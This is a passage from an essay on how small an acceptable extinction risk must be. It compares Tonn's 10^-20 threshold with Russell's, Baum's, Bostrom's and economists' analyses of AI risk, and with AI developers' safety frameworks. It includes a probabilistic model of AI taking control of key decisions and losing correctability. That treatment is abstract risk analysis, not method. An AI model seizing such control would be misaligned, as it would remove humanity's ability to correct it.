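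A better defense of Tonn's claim that humanity meets the standard by chance is that the $10^{-8}$ is a long-run average, and there may happen to be no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in the next 1,000 years. If astronomers had found every large asteroid and calculated that none would hit in that period, the risk would be much lower than the average. But to meet the standard, the objects they had missed could account for no more than a trillionth of the original danger, and comets can arrive from the outer solar system with little warning. Asteroids are also far from the worst threat. Turchin and Denkenberger assign them to Level II, with its minor tax incentives, and rank supervolcanoes and nuclear war higher.

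Humanity's long survival doesn't help much either. Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* reports that researchers have used the species' 200,000 years of existence to infer that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 14,000 a year, and probably below one in 87,000. At a risk of one in 87,000 a year, humans would have had about a 10 percent chance of lasting this long. To rule out a risk of $10^{-20}$ a year equally firmly, humans would need to have survived more than ten billion times the age of the universe. And a record of natural disasters can't be used to estimate the risk from dangers that people have only recently created.

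### Errors in the analysis

Theory can produce much lower risk estimates than observation. Johnson reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told a conference in Oxford that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the LHC was below $10^{-40}$. Taken at face value, this is twenty orders of magnitude below Tonn's limit.

But the figure is reliable only if the analysis behind it is sound, the same weakness Ord and colleagues found in collider safety reports. If the chance of a serious flaw is one in 10,000, and the chance of disaster given such a flaw is one in a million, the risk is about $10^{-10}$ whether the original calculation gave $10^{-40}$ or $10^{-400}$.

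Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds. An analysis is sound only if its background theory $T$ is adequate, the model $M$ built on the theory is adequate, and the calculations $C$ are correct:

$$P(\text{sound})=P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C)$$

If each of these has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the analysis as a whole has about a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong.

Each kind of error has happened. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood nuclear physics, but they left the decay of lithium-7 out of their model, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

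The frequency of such errors is harder to estimate. Journals in the biomedical database MEDLINE retract about six papers in 100,000, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that range probably underestimates the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but it would have to be vastly more reliable to support a figure like Mangano's.

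The safety case for the LHC shows roughly how much several independent arguments can help. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three reasons not to worry about black holes at the LHC: they should decay almost at once, any that didn't decay would probably keep an electric charge that made them easy to rule out with cosmic evidence, and any that could quickly swallow the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, the probability that all three would fail is $10^{-9}$. Getting below $10^{-20}$ would take seven such arguments, and seven arguments about the same physics are unlikely to be independent.

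The objection that a flaw could just as well mean a lower true risk is fair for ordinary probabilities, but a calculated risk of $10^{-40}$ leaves almost no room for the true risk to be lower. Ord and colleagues accept that people can predict some very small probabilities, since otherwise nobody could run a lottery, but a lottery's organizers choose the mechanism themselves and can check it against thousands of draws. Ord and colleagues also admit that their own argument could be flawed. But even if it has only a 10 percent chance of being right, a reported risk of one in a billion should rise to about one in ten million.

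A more troubling objection is that nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works for a choice between two actions, but not for a limit on humanity's total risk. If the total stays above $10^{-20}$ whatever people do, no option meets the limit.

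### Using a limit that nobody can verify

A limit can state a duty even if nobody can show they have met it. Doctors promise to do no harm, but patients don't expect them to prove that a treatment is harmless before starting it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point about evidence using the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which the engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on. Decisions about risk often depend on experts' imprecise and disputed probability estimates, and when doing nothing is itself a choice, there is nothing better to use.

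People can also rank actions without knowing whether any of them is sufficient. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a response to the review by Beard and colleagues, argues that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. For example, a way of feeding people without sunlight would help them survive an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear winter. It would lower the risk of extinction whichever of these is most likely, so decision-makers can see that it is worth considering without even a rough estimate of that risk.

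This is a good defence of having a duty, but a weaker defence of the particular number, because a limit of $10^{-10}$ would give the same ranking. The stricter limit changes when people may stop looking for improvements. The radiation rules that Kent discusses let operators stop once a risk falls below $10^{-6}$ a year, but with a limit of $10^{-20}$ people would in practice always have more to do.

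That leaves the question of how much to do. The limit is vulnerable to what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which somebody demands a sacrifice by alleging a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. The probability of a far-fetched threat might be only $10^{-15}$ a year, but that would still be 100,000 times the limit. Tonn and Stiefel's levels offer a way to respond, because a society can admit that it has exceeded the limit and still decide that Level I is the right response. But it would then knowingly accept a risk that Tonn had calculated to be unacceptable.

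## Acceptable extinction risk in the debate over AI

Several people have proposed limits on the risk of extinction from artificial intelligence, but none seems to have used Tonn's. Web searches for Tonn's name and the title of the 2009 paper find no work on AI policy that relies on its figure, although a full citation index might list some. The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, which collects numerical limits from seven fields for use in the AI debate, doesn't mention Tonn's limit.

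Baum comes closest to Tonn's threshold paper in a 2014 paper on much the same question, whether any risk to civilization can be small enough to justify a technology that would do a great deal of good. He cites Tonn's 2002 article on the distant future but not the threshold paper.

### Baum's dilemma

Baum begins by asking whether his readers would play Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone too poor to pay for a chronic illness to be cured might accept. He thinks civilization faces a similar "great downside dilemma" when a technology would greatly improve human life if it worked but could kill everyone if it failed. One of his examples is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can reason across a wide range of subjects, as humans can.

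Suppose an AGI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and a 50 percent chance of doubling the human population with no loss in quality of life. The expected population is the same whether or not anyone launches it. Baum asks what would follow if success multiplied the population by ten or a thousand instead. If the multiple is $k$, launching raises the expected population whenever the probability of disaster is below

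$$1-\frac{1}{k}$$

which is 90 percent for a tenfold increase and 99.9 percent for a thousandfold one. Kent's limit fell as the assumed future grew, because he counted only the lives that a catastrophe would destroy. Once the technology might also create lives, an enormous future can justify an enormous risk.

Baum also points out that humanity might die out without AGI. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, other dangers have a 60 percent chance of doing so, and a successful AGI would remove those dangers, then launching it raises the chance of survival from 40 to 50 percent. A limit of $10^{-20}$ does not help in choosing between the two options, because both exceed it by about the same enormous factor.

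He doesn't say which gambles are worth taking. In 2014 he thought no one needed to decide yet, and he suggested reducing poverty and other dangers so that people would never feel desperate enough to gamble on AGI. He is stricter about cooling the planet by putting particles into the stratosphere, which could cause a disastrous jump in temperature if a war or pandemic interrupted it. If civilization could survive ordinary global warming, he writes, it may be best not to do it, however unlikely an interruption is. This is close to saying that no extinction risk is acceptable when the alternative is painful but survivable.

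### Russell's one in 100 million

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, proposed a figure in December 2025, during pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk humans would accept is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He argued that AI should be no more dangerous than asteroids and the other background risks people already live with.

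He used a different argument to reach a similar figure in the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He argued that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

The first argument is the natural-risk standard that Kent rejected. With about 8 billion people alive, a risk of $10^{-8}$ a year means 80 expected deaths a year, and $10^{-9}$ means eight. Kent guessed that most people would accept no more than about ten deaths from a collider, so only the stricter end of Russell's range would satisfy them.

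Russell's nuclear argument depends on which kind of accident he starts from. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* reports that France and Russia set the limit for a large release of radiation at one in ten million ($10^{-7}$) a year. The limit for damage to the reactor core is $10^{-5}$ a year in most of the countries listed, and $10^{-4}$ in the United States and Japan. Russell makes the extinction limit 10 to 100 times stricter than the meltdown limit, so starting from $10^{-5}$ would give him a limit between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ a year.

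But a factor of 100 seems far too small for the difference between a meltdown and the death of everyone. If a large release would kill 1,000 people, extinction would kill 8 million times as many, and scaling the limit by deaths, as Kent does, gives about $10^{-14}$ a year. Russell's number therefore makes more sense as a generous upper limit than as a full measure of how bad extinction would be. That makes it more useful in an argument, since anyone who thinks AI exceeds a generous limit should also think it exceeds a stricter one.

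According to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell wants developers to prove, before releasing a product, that the risk of losing control of it is below a defined threshold. NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world* reports that Russell has also asked governments to set a separate acceptable level for each type of harm.

For now this would probably amount to a ban on the most capable systems. Russell himself testified that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on extinction risk, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work". *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* expresses similar alarm but warns that regulators who demanded tiny probabilities would get fake ones. It favors requiring developers to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The worry is fair, because very small probabilities are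 hard to verify. But that rule alone could permit a 10 percent chance of extinction if nobody knew a practicable way to reduce it.

### How high experts think the risk is

In the same interview, Russell calls current AI systems "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". This comparison depends on an estimate of their risk as well as a limit on acceptable risk. The article gives estimates of the probability of catastrophe from three people who run AI companies: 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 percent from Musk and 10 percent from Google's Sundar Pichai. In giving these estimates, none of the three is calling such a risk acceptable.

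The figures also lack a time horizon. A 10 percent chance spread over a century is about one in 1,000 a year, which is 100,000 times Russell's looser limit and a million times his stricter one. He may have calculated his multiples this way, but a shorter period would make them larger.

A more recent estimate, from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, does specify a period. His personal estimate was an extinction risk above 10 percent within a decade, although he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Hubinger joined the debate after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

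Ten percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year. That is a million times Russell's $10^{-8}$, and if Tonn's limit is also yearly,

$$\frac{10^{-2}}{10^{-20}}=10^{18}$$

times higher than Tonn would accept. If Tonn's figure covers 1,000 years, the gap grows to $10^{21}$.

Other estimates are much lower. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. These forecasters may be too optimistic, since no one would be left to penalize them for a wrong forecast if everyone died. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the risk below 0.01 percent. Even 0.01 percent is $10^{16}$ times Tonn's threshold of $10^{-20}$, so people who disagree sharply about AI risk would still have to agree that AI fails his test.

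Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, break the estimates into four parts. Let $p_1$ be the chance that somebody develops transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and $p_2$ the chance that it then takes control of the most important decisions. Let $p_3$ be the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and $p_4$ the chance that its goals are good at first but it can't correct them when something goes wrong later. The probability of doom, which includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction, is

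$$p_1p_2p_3+p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

Setting all four probabilities at 50 percent gives 19 percent. Someone who knows almost nothing can therefore arrive at an estimate near 20 percent, which is a reason not to treat it as a measurement. A figure as low as Tonn's is much harder to justify. Even if $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ were each one in a million, the first term would be $10^{-18}$, still 100 times Tonn's figure.

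### What a social planner would accept

Economists can weigh the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction in a single calculation. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares that risk with faster economic growth. Growiec and Prettner extend the approach to risks that appear long after AI takes over. They imagine a social planner, a decision-maker who wants to maximize human welfare over time, and calculate the level of risk at which this planner would be indifferent between building transformative AI and not building it.

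In their model, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover. A takeover might raise growth to 30 percent, but with probability $p$ it kills everyone immediately and reduces future welfare to zero. If $W_0$ is total welfare without AI and $W_A$ is total welfare with safe AI, the planner is indifferent when $(1-p)W_A=W_0$, so the highest acceptable risk is

$$p=1-\frac{W_0}{W_A}$$

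The result depends mainly on how much people gain from becoming richer. The model gives the welfare from consumption $C$, measured as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive, as

$$u(C)=\frac{C^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}$$

where $\theta$ stands for risk aversion. When $\theta$ is 1 the formula becomes $\log C$, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. When $\theta$ is above 1, welfare can never exceed $1/(\theta-1)$, and even fantastic wealth is worth only so much risk. With 30 percent growth, and welfare losing 3 percent of its weight for each year of delay, the limits are:

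| Risk aversion ($\theta$) | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.28 percent |
| 2 | 0.00115 percent |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, because most studies of individual behaviour find values above 1. (One passage misprints the resulting limit as 0.0028 percent.)

The number of future people has no effect on these limits if it is the same with and without AI. Multiplying the population in both futures by a billion leaves $W_0/W_A$ unchanged but would lower Kent's limit by a factor of a billion.

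The 0.28 percent limit depends heavily on the minimum level of consumption the model assumes. The published results imply that the model puts today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum, probably because it measures consumption in dollars and sets the minimum at one dollar. At that level, with $\theta$ at 1.5, people already have more than 99 percent of the greatest possible welfare, so AI can add almost nothing. If today's consumption were ten times the minimum, the same formula would give a limit of about 20 percent. The paper doesn't report this case, but it seems at least as realistic.

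In an economic model that discounts future welfare at 3 percent a year, the planner would, under the preferred assumptions, build an AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as the extinction came at least 196 years later. All the welfare after that date is worth only about 0.28 percent of the total. Anyone who accepts Tonn's duty of fairness to later generations would have to reject this calculation, even if the economics is sound.

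Under some assumptions, the planner would refuse AI if it created a danger that kept rising with consumption, however slowly. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.7 and the planner discounts the future by only 0.2 percent a year. Ordinary growth then adds to welfare faster than discounting reduces it, so total welfare without AI is infinite. With the rising danger, extinction would eventually be certain and total welfare would be finite. The same assumptions give no answer for a one-off risk, because welfare is infinite both without AI and with safe AI.

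Growiec and Prettner say that a planner with their preferred assumptions would also "never" accept a danger that rises with consumption. However, their detailed results allow AI if the link between consumption and danger is "extremely close to zero".

In this model, a tolerable risk can still be well worth reducing. When $\theta$ is 1, the planner would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction if the only alternative were to give up transformative AI forever. But the planner would also sacrifice 87.5 percent of consumption every year to eliminate a 10 percent chance of extinction.

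A cost-benefit limit has another weakness that a fixed threshold avoids. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that people who come to believe extinction is more likely have a reason to care less about the future, because humanity is less likely to reach it. If the perceived risk rises from 0.1 to 1 percent a year, the chance of humanity surviving another century falls from 90 to 37 percent, and the value of any benefit that arrives then falls in proportion. Investing in prevention therefore becomes less attractive as the perceived risk grows, unless people believe the investment will reduce it.

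### Bostrom's case for people now alive

Growiec and Prettner compare AI with a future in which people keep getting richer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) objects that without AI, people now alive will die within a few decades. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, so in Baum's terms he sees everyone as already the desperate player.

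His simplest model counts only existing people. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence produced medicine that kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, average life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a probability $x$ of immediate extinction, launching it increases life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. The result is very sensitive to the medicine. If people gained only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

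Kent also counted only people alive today when he set his limit of $10^{-15}$ a year, so ignoring future generations can't explain why Bostrom's limit is so much higher. Bostrom's limit is higher because AI might save the same people it endangers, whereas nobody expected a collider to do that.

Average life expectancy is a poor guide to what is acceptable. Killing 34 of every 35 people so that the survivor could live 1,400 years would leave the average unchanged. Bostrom's later models partly address this by giving extra years less value as a life gets longer. The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for 8 billion people, many of whom would say no.

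Besides launching now or never launching, Bostrom considers waiting while researchers make AI safer, and asks how long the wait should be. Suppose the risk today is 20 percent, and further work could halve it. Launching now gives an average of $0.8\times1400=1{,}120$ years of life. If the work takes two years, about 5 percent of people die in the meantime, but the average rises to about 1,200 years, so waiting is better. If the work takes ten years, about 22 percent die first and the average falls to about 990, so people now alive would do better to launch at once.

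Anyone mainly concerned with humanity's survival should wait in both cases, as long as other dangers don't add 10 percentage points of risk in the meantime. The disagreement with Tonn is greatest here, because obligations to future generations favour a delay that would deprive many living people of their chance of a longer life.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom finds that the best delay is no more than a few years for most of the risks and rates of progress he considers. He often favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes this as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In a note to the forum version of his paper, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he left out the perspective that aims to minimize existential risk.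 His argument therefore can't settle what risk is acceptable all things considered.

### What AI developers use instead

Regulators in other industries do set numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of British nuclear power, where a risk of death above $10^{-4}$ per plant per year is "unacceptable" and one below $10^{-6}$ is "broadly acceptable".

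Developers of the most advanced AI more often use capability thresholds, which require them to add safeguards once a model can do something specific, such as give substantial help with a major cyberattack. A developer can test for such an ability, whereas nobody knows how to measure a one-in-100-million chance of extinction. But a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk remains after the safeguards are in place, or how much would be acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points to recent proposals to tie capability thresholds to numerical levels of risk.

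Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to a baseline. They use different baselines, and some baselines can hide a growing danger. For example, suppose existing models carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and a company accepts any new model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points. If each accepted model becomes part of the next baseline, the total risk can reach 3 percent after 20 releases.

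*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 3 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The company had promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level and to avoid "severe harm" but defined neither term. It also had no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that an AI will pursue goals its makers didn't intend. The evaluation recommended stating a maximum probability and severity for each kind of risk.
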